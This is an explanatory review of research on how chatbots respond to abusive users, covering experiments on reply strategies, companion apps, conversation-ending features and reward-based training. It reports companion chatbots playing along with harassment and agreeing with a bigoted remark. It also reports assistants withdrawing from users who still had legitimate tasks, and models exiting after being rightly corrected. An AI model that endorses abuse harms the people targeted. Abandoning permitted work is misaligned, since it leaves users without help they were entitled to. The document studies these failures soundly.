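With each chatbot, users are more hostile after an apology than after other replies. But chatbot A, which apologises twice as often, gets less hostility overall because it fails less.

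The users differ between models too. The share of opening messages that the classifier flagged as harassment, before the model had replied, ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the apologetic models attracted calmer users and frustrated them less. Less frustration looks like the more likely reason, because a model's apology rate had almost no correlation with hostility in opening messages.

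The researchers also suspect that an empty apology annoys people. More than half of the genuine apologies in a small sample offered no fix. To test this suspicion, a developer would have to add or remove the apology at random and leave the rest of the reply unchanged. Until someone does, it makes sense to focus on correcting the mistake.

### The possible replies

Suppose a chatbot has given a user two spreadsheet formulas that don't work, and the user calls it a useless tin can. The chatbot could respond in any of these ways, or combine several of them.

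| Reply | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Ignore | The chatbot sends nothing. |
| Change the subject | "Have you seen any good films lately?" |
| Refuse | "I'd prefer not to respond to that." |
| Joke | "Tin cans are very useful. Ask any soup." |
| Empathise | "Two broken formulas in a row would annoy anyone." |
| Set a boundary | "I'm glad to keep helping, but please leave out the insults." |
| Argue back | "That was rude, and it isn't fair either." |
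| Keep working | "The range should start at B2, not B1. Here is the corrected formula." |
| End the conversation | "I'm closing this chat." |

Changing the subject would be odd here because the user still needs a formula. It makes more sense when a user starts making sexual remarks to a small-talk chatbot, the situation most of the early experiments studied.

### What observers and users think of the replies

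Cercas Curry and Rieser asked people which replies to sexual harassment were appropriate. They condensed the abuse in their customer conversations into 109 typical messages, sent these to commercial assistants, older scripted chatbots and chatbots trained on data, and collected 2,441 replies. Crowdworkers rated whether each reply would be acceptable behaviour at work. The scores run from 0 to 1.

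| Reply | Questions about gender or sexuality | Sexual comments | Sexual insults | Sexual demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.478 | 0.493 | 0.491 | 0.465 |
| No answer | 0.422 | 0.470 | 0.465 | 0.420 |
| Avoiding a direct answer | 0.376 | 0.414 | 0.417 | 0.483 |
| Telling the user off | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.434 |
| Joke | 0.440 | 0.396 | – | 0.432 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.345 | 0.393 | 0.327 | 0.333 |

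Polite refusal was rated highest overall, and flirting and insulting the user back were rated lowest. The best alternative depended on the offence. Telling the user off was rated higher after an insult than after a question about the chatbot's gender. Avoiding a direct answer ranked first after sexual demands but near the bottom after questions about gender. Ratings also varied by age. Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes 0.308, the lowest score of any reply, while younger groups gave them between 0.427 and 0.445.

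Most of these differences are small compared with the spread of individual ratings, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The replies also came from different chatbots, so a strategy's score partly reflects how well those chatbots phrased it. The raters were onlookers, and the replies they found appropriate may not be the ones that calm the person who sent the abuse.

In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) assigned 98 participants to insult, threaten or swear at three voice assistants in turn. One assistant avoided the abuse, one empathised and one counterattacked. After each session, the participants reported how guilty, angry and ashamed they felt. They felt less angry and more guilty with the empathic assistant than with either of the others, and earlier research had linked such emotions to less aggression. But the researchers told these participants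 to be abusive, and people who abuse a chatbot by choice may feel no guilt about it.

### Which replies stop the abuse

Two experiments on the same Alexa chatbot measured what real users did after it replied to an offensive message. Paranjape and colleagues (2020) reported the first in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*. Li and colleagues ran the second, recording 13,276 offensive conversations over three months. The chatbot used one strategy throughout each conversation. The table gives the share of conversations in which the user was offensive again.

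| Strategy | Paranjape and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Politely avoid the topic | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Avoid, using the user's name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| Avoid and change the subject | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Avoid, use the name and change the subject | 34.6% | 40.6% |
| Empathise and change the subject | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Object and change the subject | 56.7% | 47.1% |
| Ask why the user said it | 52.0% | 95.2% |
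| Ask why, using the name | 63.8% | 94.7% |

The same strategy worked best in both experiments, but the results suggest different reasons. In the first, using the name made most of the difference, and changing the subject without it didn't help. In the second, changing the subject halved the rate of repeat offences, and the name helped only in combination with it. One difference is that Li and colleagues used a strategy only when a user sent one of 500 common and openly offensive messages, or a longer message ending in one. Their offenders may therefore have been more determined, which could explain the 92% after plain avoidance but not why changing the subject worked better for them.

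A simple explanation for the result of the second, larger experiment is that a chatbot that only declines a topic leaves the user to choose the next one. Users who offended again nearly always did so in their next message after plain avoidance, but took about seven messages to do so after a change of subject. Users who stopped offending kept talking for about 13 messages after a change of subject, compared with one after plain avoidance, so changing the subject didn't succeed by driving people away.

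The benefit of using a name is less certain, because the chatbot could use one only if the user had volunteered it, and people who introduce themselves may be more cooperative to begin with. The second experiment is also only weak evidence that empathy works better than avoidance, as the researchers acknowledge. Empathy's advantage was about 3.5 points when both kinds of reply changed the subject. The printed margins of error appear to be single standard errors, so the usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide.

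Li and colleagues warn against adopting avoidance based on these numbers alone. If a chatbot with a female voice never objects to sexual remarks, users may conclude that people elsewhere won't object either. Dinan and colleagues caution that a strategy that does well on repeat offences can still fall short in other ways. But the same experiments suggest that a chatbot can object to offensive remarks and still reduce abuse. In both experiments, users offended again about as often when the chatbot called the remark inappropriate before changing the subject as when it politely avoided the topic.

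Mild disagreement doesn't seem to put users off either. In another test by Paranjape and colleagues, the chatbot exchanged opinions about harmless subjects such as food and animals. About 59% of users wanted to continue, whether the chatbot always agreed with them or listened first and then disagreed. When it disagreed and then gave in, the figure fell to 53%. Disagreeing about a bigoted remark is harder than disagreeing about food, so this is only weak evidence about how to reply to offensive users.

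### Can a chatbot change how people behave?

A user who stops abusing a chatbot may still abuse people. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could have a lasting effect on users' behavior. Working with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities, they invited people whose toxic comment had just been removed to talk with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They assigned each of the 893 participants to one of several chatbots or to a control group that had no conversation.

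In the first round, the chatbots asked why the person had written the comment. Some then told stories or cited the community's rules. Many participants became defensive or found the chatbots condescending, and 29% of the conversations contained hostility. In the second round, the chatbots asked broader questions, for example about something the person had done online and wasn't proud of. Hostility fell to 11% of conversations, and the share in which people reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. Part of this change may come from who took part, because only 9% of people invited to the second round accepted, compared with 20% in the first. Still, the defensiveness fits with Li and colleagues' finding that asking abusive users for their reasons invites more abuse.

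Over the following month, none of the chatbots made a statistically significant difference. Participants' comments were about as toxic as the control group's, and moderators were about as likely to remove one. Reflective conversations didn't predict better behaviour either. Foote and colleagues suggest that people may have said what sounded good, or meant it and failed to follow through. They also suggest that those who had good conversations may have rarely posted toxic comments before, which would leave little room for improvement. The people with the worst records were indeed more likely to be hostile to the chatbot.

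The conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side, so a longer programme might do better. But the result is a reason to be cautious about the guilt that Chin and colleagues measured, since people can express regret to a chatbot without changing their behaviour.

### Companion chatbots that play along

Some chatbots do none of the things that the experiments favoured. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, taken from screenshots that users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They selected messages that OpenAI's moderation classifier scored as harmful and used GPT-4.1 to sort the chatbots' replies into types. The chatbots played along with about 45% of harassing messages and 60–70% of sexual or violent ones, and refused fewer than 10%. In one exchange,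 a user said they found it funny to laugh at minorities, and the chatbot agreed completely. Baheti and colleagues found the same failure in chatbots trained on Reddit.

These percentages are rough. GPT-4.1's labels matched human ones only 61% of the time on a sample of 100 replies. People also post the screenshots they find striking, so the collection exaggerates how often such exchanges happen. And the category doesn't distinguish playing along with violence in a story that both sides treat as fiction from endorsing an attack on a real group.

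User approval is a poor guide to a good reply, as the reactions on Reddit show. When people posted harmful exchanges there, the most common theme in the comments was amusement. A developer who judged the companions by how much users enjoyed them could easily conclude that playing along was a success.

### When an abusive user still needs help

People now use assistants mostly for tasks, and a user can be abusive while asking for something harmless. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight assistants in this situation in July 2026. Each conversation had five user messages. The first was a neutral request for help with coding, facts, planning or writing. The next four continued the same task but escalated from frustration to an insult, then to personal abuse and finally to sustained abuse. The researchers ran eight versions of this script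 three times each in both English and Chinese, for 48 conversations per assistant. Another eight conversations per assistant contained constant frustration without personal insults, which brought the total across all assistants to 448.

Three language models labelled every reply by majority vote. The researchers counted a reply as hard disengagement if it said that the assistant would not continue and offered no way to resume. They counted any other step back, such as pausing until the user was ready, as soft withdrawal. Separate labels recorded whether the reply offered further help, contained actual work on a task, or objected to the user's tone. The table shows how many of each assistant's 48 final replies received each label.

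| Assistant | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Offered further help | Did task work | Set a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |
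| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |

The differences in hard disengagement are far larger than chance would produce, and Gemini stayed in first place whichever script the researchers left out. An assistant with no cases in 48 could still have a true rate of up to about 7%.

Both Claude models said in every final reply that they were still available to help, but Fable 5 worked on the task in only seven of those replies and Opus 4.8 in eight. The totals imply that at least 32 of Grok 4.5's final replies and 26 of GPT-5.5's both objected to the abuse and continued the task. For a user with a legitimate task, that combination looks like the best reply in the table, though the study didn't measure whether real users calmed down, came back or got what they needed.

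Gemini never objected to the user's tone. Its closing replies were typically short, such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." An assistant could also say this to obey a user who had told it to go away, and the labels don't distinguish obedience from withdrawal.

Abuse had to build up before any assistant left. Hard disengagement appeared in none of the replies to the first three messages, four of 384 replies to the fourth and 62 of 384 replies to the fifth, so a shorter test would have missed nearly all of it. The overall rate was almost the same in English (30 of 192) and Chinese (32 of 192). On the two scripts used in both the abusive and the frustrated conditions, it occurred in 11 of 96 abusive conversations and one of 64 frustrated ones. The conditions differed in wording as well as severity, so Guey and colleagues don't treat this as proof that personal abuse was the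 cause.

The automatic labels were more reliable for hard disengagement than for soft withdrawal. Compared with human coders on six of the assistants, they had an F1 of 0.84 for the former and 0.64 to 0.68 for the latter. The human coders also agreed less with one another about soft withdrawal. The labelling models received only the last message and the reply to it, so the labels can't show whether the work was correct, whether it matched the original request, or whether an earlier reply had already finished the job. The researchers chose their final analysis after seeing the outcomes. They tested the assistants through the companies' APIs with no added instructions, so the same models may behave differently in a consumer app.

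### Ending the conversation

A chatbot that declares a conversation over may still continue it, so to end one it needs a function that stops the user from sending more messages. In four of the conversations that Guey and colleagues ran, the assistant declared the conversation over after the fourth message. The script sent the fifth anyway, and only one of the four assistants repeated that the conversation was finished.

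Early on, Microsoft's Bing Chat had instructions to stop responding and end the conversation during a confrontation with the user, according to *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025). Users complained that it did so too often. Ensign and colleagues think the main purpose was to avoid controversial output. If so, the feature worked much like a filter with a very blunt fallback.

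In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a similar ability to end conversations in its consumer apps, but for a different reason. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents it mainly as a precaution for the models' own welfare. The company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but considers the feature an easy way to reduce the harm if they do. In tests before release, Opus 4 strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed a pattern of "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, also treats their moral status as an open question that is serious enough to justify caution.

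The argument for letting Claude end abusive conversations holds even without proof that a model can suffer, as long as the feature does little harm, and Anthropic's rules limit that harm. Claude may end a conversation only after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or if the user asks it to. It must not do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can open a new chat at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that Claude kept chatting when a reporter tried to trigger the feature.

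Under these rules, a user who loses one thread can start another a few seconds later, so the feature does little to deter abuse. The main argument for it is therefore the one about welfare. Auren, a personal-growth app built on Claude, has a stricter version in which the model can block a user permanently or for a period it chooses.

Giving a model more freedom to leave also has a risk, because models sometimes leave when users aren't abusive. Ensign and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, gave three openly available models the option to exit while continuing real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The models left 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and how the researchers offered the exit. After allowing for false exits and the effect of continuing another model's conversation, the researchers estimate a true range of 0.06% to 7%.

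In up to 13% of conversations, a model left even though it would not have refused the request, so leaving was not simply a stronger form of refusal. Prompts designed to break a model's safety training made two models refuse less but tended to make them leave more. Some exits would have punished users who had done nothing wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, apparently because it had lost confidence in its ability to give accurate answers.

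## Can the handling of offensive users be reduced to a reward?

A developer may want a chatbot to correct an abusive user's broken formula and ask the user to drop the insults. Before using that preference to select responses or train the chatbot, the developer has to turn it into a number, usually by combining a score for helpfulness with a penalty for offence. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) calls a fixed combination of this kind "reward shaping". In its strict sense, the term covers only changes to the reward that leave the best behaviour unchanged, but developers add a penalty for offence to change that behaviour.

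### Reward shaping in the strict sense

Reward shaping gives a learner extra rewards along the way, so it learns faster than it would from a single reward at the end. Poorly chosen extra rewards can teach it the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

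Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The developer gives every situation, or state, *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the learner moves from *s* to *s'*, its reward *R* becomes

$$R' = R + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A bicycle that rides towards the goal gains potential and loses it again on the way back, so circling no longer pays. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same whatever potential the developer chooses. They also proved that any other addition can change the best policy in some task. A particular task may tolerate more, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that are harmless in a given one.

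The potentials are harmless because they cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over a task that ends after *N* steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left[ \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The learner's actions affect the final potential but not the starting potential Φ(*s*₀), so the final potential can lead the learner to prefer a worse ending. In Grześ's example, one ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The learner prefers the unrewarded ending unless γ is below about 0.1. Grześ therefore requires the potential to be zero wherever a task stops.

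A chatbot that answers a single message *x* with a reply *y* takes one step and stops. With *N* = 1 and a final potential of zero, the shaped reward is

$$R'(x, y) = R(x, y) + \gamma \cdot 0 - \Phi(x) = R(x, y) - \Phi(x)$$

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from the reward for every reply to a given message, so it can't change which reply is best. The subtracted amount works like the average reward that a policy gradient method subtracts as a baseline. This still holds if each word counts as a step, because the potentials of the half-written replies cancel when the rewards are summed.

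To get a toxicity penalty from this formula, the developer must break the rule about endings by giving each finished reply a potential of −*T*(*y*), where *T* is its toxicity. With γ = 1, the shaped reward is then *R* − *T*(*y*) − Φ(*x*). Because the amount added differs from reply to reply, the theorem no longer guarantees that the best reply stays the same. This may be an excellent change, but the developer has to defend the new goal on its merits.

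In a longer conversation, even a constant reward for each reply can change the goal. If every polite reply earns one point, a chatbot earns more by keeping an angry user talking for ten turns than by solving the problem in one.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) came close to strict shaping when they trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text. One version received a single reward at the end, equal to one minus the text's toxicity score from Perspective. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score before the sentence minus the score after it. If later rewards count in full, the sentence rewards add up to the single reward apart from a constant, so both versions have the same goal.

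The researchers drew four continuations of each test prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. These scores averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent. Showing the model where the toxicity arose helped reduce it further. Perspective supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so the test was circular, though this affects the comparison between the two trained versions less.

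### Three replies to an insult

Suppose the user with the broken spreadsheet formulas calls the chatbot a useless tin can, and it drafts three replies. The evasive one suggests talking about something else. Another asks the user to leave out the insults and corrects the formula. The third says that only an idiot would have missed the mistake, then corrects the formula and explains the error in more detail. With invented ratings for toxicity *T* and helpfulness *H*, and a weight *w* on helpfulness, the reward is

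$$R = wH - T$$

| Candidate reply | *T* | *H* | *w* = 0 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 0.02 | 0.05 | **−0.02** | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Boundary plus help | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.10 | **0.70** | 7.90 |
| Counter-insult plus help | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.00 | **8.10** |

With a toxicity score alone, the evasive reply scores highest, and the system of Cai and colleagues would choose it if its scorer gave the same ratings. The reply that sets a boundary and offers help scores highest at any weight between about 0.11 and 8. Above that, the counter-insult scores highest because its explanation is slightly better.

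The range is wide, so a developer with good ratings doesn't need to choose the weight very precisely. A biased scorer narrows the range. If the word "insults" raised the toxicity score of the boundary reply from 0.10 to 0.60, that reply would get the highest reward only at weights between about 0.8 and 3. A weight that works for this message could then fail for another.

### Objections to using a reward

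The example considers a single reply in isolation, but a reply's effects appear in the user's later messages. In the larger Alexa experiment, users repeated the abuse about half as often when the chatbot changed the subject as when it only declined to discuss the topic, yet a toxicity scorer would rate both kinds of reply as harmless.

This is a fair criticism of most existing scorers, but a reward can count later events too. It can even pack them into a score for one reply. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the total reward that the best possible policy would expect from state *s* onwards. If the developer uses *V*\* as the potential, the expected shaped reward for a reply is

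$$\mathbb{E}\left[ R + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s) \right]$$

which is zero for the best reply and negative for any worse one. As Klassen notes, this choice would make learning easy. But nobody knows *V*\* for conversations with angry people, and estimating it would take many recorded conversations.

Rewarding the whole conversation also creates new problems. If a chatbot loses a point for every abusive message it receives, it scores best by closing the chat after the first insult, even if the frustrated user still needs a working formula.

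People also disagree about which reply is acceptable. When crowdworkers gave Dai and colleagues a single overall preference between two replies, they agreed with one another 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Combining the two questions had caused some of the disagreement, but most of it remained after they were separated.

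Disagreement can even leave a group with no consistent ranking. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank ignoring an insult, joking about it and setting a boundary as follows:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ignore | Joke | Boundary |
| B | Joke | Boundary | Ignore |
| C | Boundary | Ignore | Joke |

Suppose two-thirds of users prefer that a dialogue system ignore an offensive message rather than joke about it, two-thirds prefer a joke to a boundary, and two-thirds prefer a boundary to ignoring the message. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because they form a cycle. A developer can average people's ratings instead, but then has to decide how much one person's mild annoyance counts against another's distress. Anyone who writes a rule for all users faces the same decision, so the objection applies to any single standard, not just to a reward.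 A reward can at least vary with what a particular user has asked for.

Another objection is that a single number does not distinguish leaving, pausing and continuing. A toxicity scorer would give nearly the same score to a polite goodbye, an offer to resume when the user is ready, and a corrected formula. Guey and colleagues labeled these separately because the difference matters to someone with a task to finish.

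However, the system has to send one reply, so it has to rank the options. A single number does little harm at that point if the developer calculates it from separate judgements and keeps a record of them. Firm exceptions need more care. One example is Anthropic's rule that Claude must not end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk. In an ordinary weighted sum, other qualities could outweigh this exception. With *w* = 1 in the earlier formula, rewards run from −1 to 1, so a penalty of more than 2 for breaking it would make the exception binding.

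Finally, scoring can't find a reply that the chatbot never drafts. If one draft in 1,000 both sets a boundary and continues the task, a batch of 16 contains such a reply only 1.6% of the time. Training with a policy gradient has the same problem, because it can only reinforce replies that the chatbot drafts. This is a real limit, but it comes from the supply of drafts and not from the use of a reward, since even a wise person choosing from the same 16 would fail just as often.

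### The strongest answer to the objections

The strongest argument that the handling of offensive users can be reduced to a reward is that a reward can represent any consistent ranking of replies. A ranking is consistent if it compares every pair of replies, allowing ties, and if whenever reply A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, A also ranks at least as high as C. A chatbot has a limited vocabulary and a maximum reply length, so it has a finite number of possible replies, and the developer can give the worst reply to a message 0, the next worst 1, and so on. The ranking can depend on the whole conversation, the operator's instructions and the likely effects on later turns.

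The claim that no reward could capture good behaviour towards offensive users therefore implies that good behaviour has no consistent ranking. The circular majorities show that this can happen when a developer combines many people's views. The other objections show only that particular rewards are poor, or that a good reward isn't enough by itself.

This answer is sound, but it assumes a finished ranking. Somebody has already decided whether a chatbot should leave after the fifth insult, and the reward merely records that decision. In practice, developers have a limited number of labelled examples and must estimate the rest of the ranking. Choosing the highest-scoring replies then favours those that the estimate overrates, an effect known as the winner's curse.

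A ranking also doesn't show how much better one reply is than another. This matters in training, though not when a system only picks the top draft. Suppose a chatbot was initially as likely to write the evasive reply as the one that sets a boundary and helps, and training reaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty with λ = 0.2. If the boundary reply's reward is 0.1 higher, the trained chatbot still writes the evasive reply 38% of the time when it writes one of the two. If the reward is 1 point higher, that falls to 0.7%, even though the ranking is the same.

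The objections don't rule out a reward in principle, but the answer to them doesn't show that any existing score is good enough. The other methods that developers have tried differ mainly in where they add the judgement that these scores lack.

### A separate limit on harm

One approach is to set a limit on harm instead of trading it off against helpfulness. In Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dai and colleagues trained a reward model *R* on people's judgements of helpfulness and a cost model *C* on their judgements of harm. Crowdworkers first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, then compared replies on helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

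The cost model learns from both the comparisons and the safety labels. Training pushes the scores of harmful replies above zero and the scores of safe replies below zero, so zero separates safe from harmful replies for every message, unlike in models trained only on comparisons. When the researchers instead used an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

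The chatbot then maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x, y)] + d \le 0$$

A larger *d* makes the limit stricter. To enforce it, the researchers trained the chatbot on *R* − λ*C*, where λ is now the weight on cost. They raised λ when the average cost was too high and lowered it when the chatbot was safe enough.

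Over three rounds, the share of replies that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people rated the replies as more helpful. The chatbot was Alpaca-7B, an early open model with little safety training, so it had a lot of room to improve. From the second round, the researchers added new provocative prompts that had exposed weaknesses.

Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adjustable weight in GPT-4's evaluations. In theory, training with a fixed weight equal to the final λ would optimize for the same compromise, so the advantage probably came from adjusting the weight during training or from reaching a value between those tested.

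At any moment, Safe RLHF is therefore training on a single reward. The developer chooses how much harm to tolerate, and training finds the weight. That choice is easier to explain, but it is still a judgement. The limit also applies to the cost model's scores, not to actual harm. Across the three rounds, the cost model gave 4% to 15% of test replies a score on the wrong side of zero, the line between harmless and harmful.

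Limiting the average cost also allows rare but very harmful replies. If *d* is zero, 99 replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 50 satisfy the limit, because their average cost is −0.49. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to meet the limit, but settled for the average because it is difficult to guarantee that all possible replies are safe. Their method also covers only single-turn conversations, so it doesn't answer the objection about later effects.

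Newer versions address some of these problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays within the limit, and proposes a test that guarantees this with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the chatbot generates its reply. The same paper describes RAD, another 2026 method, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of only the average. All of these methods still depend on a cost model that recognises bad replies.

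### Written rules and safe completions

A developer can also build the reward from a written policy. Yuan and colleagues briefly describe OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, which split a policy into clauses and use them to give detailed feedback. For the tin-can insult, hypothetical clauses might require the reply to contain no insult, ask the user to stop, continue the task and let the user return to a civil conversation. If each clause is worth one point, the reply that sets a boundary and helps with the task scores four, while the evasive reply and the counter-insult score two each.

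The total is still one number, but a critic can see which clauses produced it. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't comment on a user's tone can argue for removing the clause that rewards it. The developer still has to choose the clauses and their weights, and the formula that combines them can undo a good rule, as Sparrow's lenient geometric mean did.

OpenAI's safe-completion training also uses a written policy, along with a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety. If safety is one minus toxicity, the three replies to the tin-can insult score 0.05, 0.72 and 0.09, so the reply that sets a boundary and still helps scores highest, without anyone having to choose a weight. But multiplying the two is still a choice about how to trade helpfulness against safety, and it can be too lenient.

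Before reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues train the chatbot on example replies without showing it the policy, so the method doesn't rely on the reward to discover good replies. A model that has read the policy writes the examples, giving reasoning and an answer for each prompt. From these, the chatbot learns to choose between answering fully, giving a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and declining with a brief reason and an alternative. This deals with the objection about undrafted replies, at least for the kinds of reply in the examples.

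In the controlled comparison with refusal training, one of the larger safety gains was on malicious prompts about hate. The researchers also asked people who were not shown OpenAI's policy to compare the two models on prompts about illicit behaviour. These reviewers judged 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

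*ALTSTEER* (2026) continues in this direction, keeping a model's refusals but steering them towards explanations and constructive alternatives. Both methods focus on what the user asks for, so they offer little guidance on whether to object, pause or end the conversation when a user is abusive but the request is harmless, such as one for a spreadsheet formula.

### Examples and norms in the prompt

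Another way to get better drafts is to show the chatbot good replies before it writes. Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, searched 42,000 conversations for those most similar to the current one and put up to ten in the prompt. Each contained an unsafe message and a constructive reply. The chatbot needed no training, and a developer who finds a new kind of provocation can add an example of how to answer it.

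The researchers tested several methods on a 6.7-billion-parameter model, using provocative messages from a different source than the examples. They measured safety with a classifier that took both the message and the reply as input, and used GPT-3.5 to compare the replies for overall quality.

| Method | Safe replies | Average win rate for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chatbot | 57.8% | 42.9% |
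| Training on safe replies | 74.2% | 41.9% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 77.6% | 69.1% |
| DIRECTOR | 79.8% | 43.0% |

The examples made the chatbot almost as safe as DIRECTOR did, without making its replies as dull. The gap in safety was eight points instead of two when measured with Perspective, which scores only the reply. The researchers suspect Perspective wrongly flagged replies that confronted the user's remark.

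People who compared a larger version of the chatbot with and without examples found it more constructive with examples on both test sets. But on messages from the same source as the examples, they found it more engaging without examples in 46% of comparisons and with them in 35%. On the other set, they found it more engaging with examples in 54% of comparisons and without them in 27%. The conversations had at most two turns, so the results don't show what happens when a user persists. The examples also reflect the judgement of the crowdworkers who wrote them, and Meade and colleagues caution that other cultures may have different ideas of a good reply.

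In *GrounDial*, Kim, Dai and colleagues (2024) retrieved short social norms, such as "It's wrong to torture animals," instead of examples. They put the three closest norms before the user's message and steered the choice of each word towards the words in the norms. They tested this on a small version of BlenderBot, measuring how many replies were safe and how many agreed with the norm people had written for that conversation.

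| Method | Safe | Agrees with the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chatbot | 67.0% | 32.0% |
| Norms in the prompt | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| Steering alone | 83.6% | 38.6% |
| Both | 77.4% | 46.4% |
| Training on safe replies | 87.2% | 39.2% |

Adding norms to the prompt hardly improved safety. When a user planned to give a baby a rattlesnake to play with, the chatbot called it a good idea and said it hoped the snake wouldn't bite. Steering made the replies safer but often only neutral, and combining the two sometimes produced misspelled words. The test was also easier than real use, because the collection of 6,868 norms included the right one for every conversation. The chatbot had only 400 million parameters, and a more capable model would probably follow a norm in its prompt better.

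GrounDial also steers its responses with a reward, adjusting word probabilities to better match the retrieved norms. Retrieval is most useful for supplying drafts, and people still have to decide which examples and norms belong in the collection.

### Written policies for behaviour

Companies also publish long documents describing how their models should behave, which can include distinctions that a toxicity score misses. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model should generally roast a user who asks for it, even though one of its default policies is against abuse. The user's request overrides that default but not the hard safety rules. A scorer that penalised every insult equally would block the roast.

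Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on rules. The company says it generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement, partly so that the model can act well in situations its rules don't cover. With this approach, Anthropic comes closest to accepting that nobody can write the right reply to every offensive user in advance.

A written policy changes a chatbot's behaviour only if the developer puts it in the prompt or uses it in training, and training often uses a reward again. In safe-completion training, for example, the safety score measures how well a reply follows the written policy, so the policy guides the reward instead of replacing it. This is still an improvement, because users and critics can dispute a sentence about roasting more easily than a weight of 0.11. But even a clear policy against abuse, combined with a duty to help, doesn't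 settle whether a chatbot should keep correcting a user's formulas after the fifth insult.
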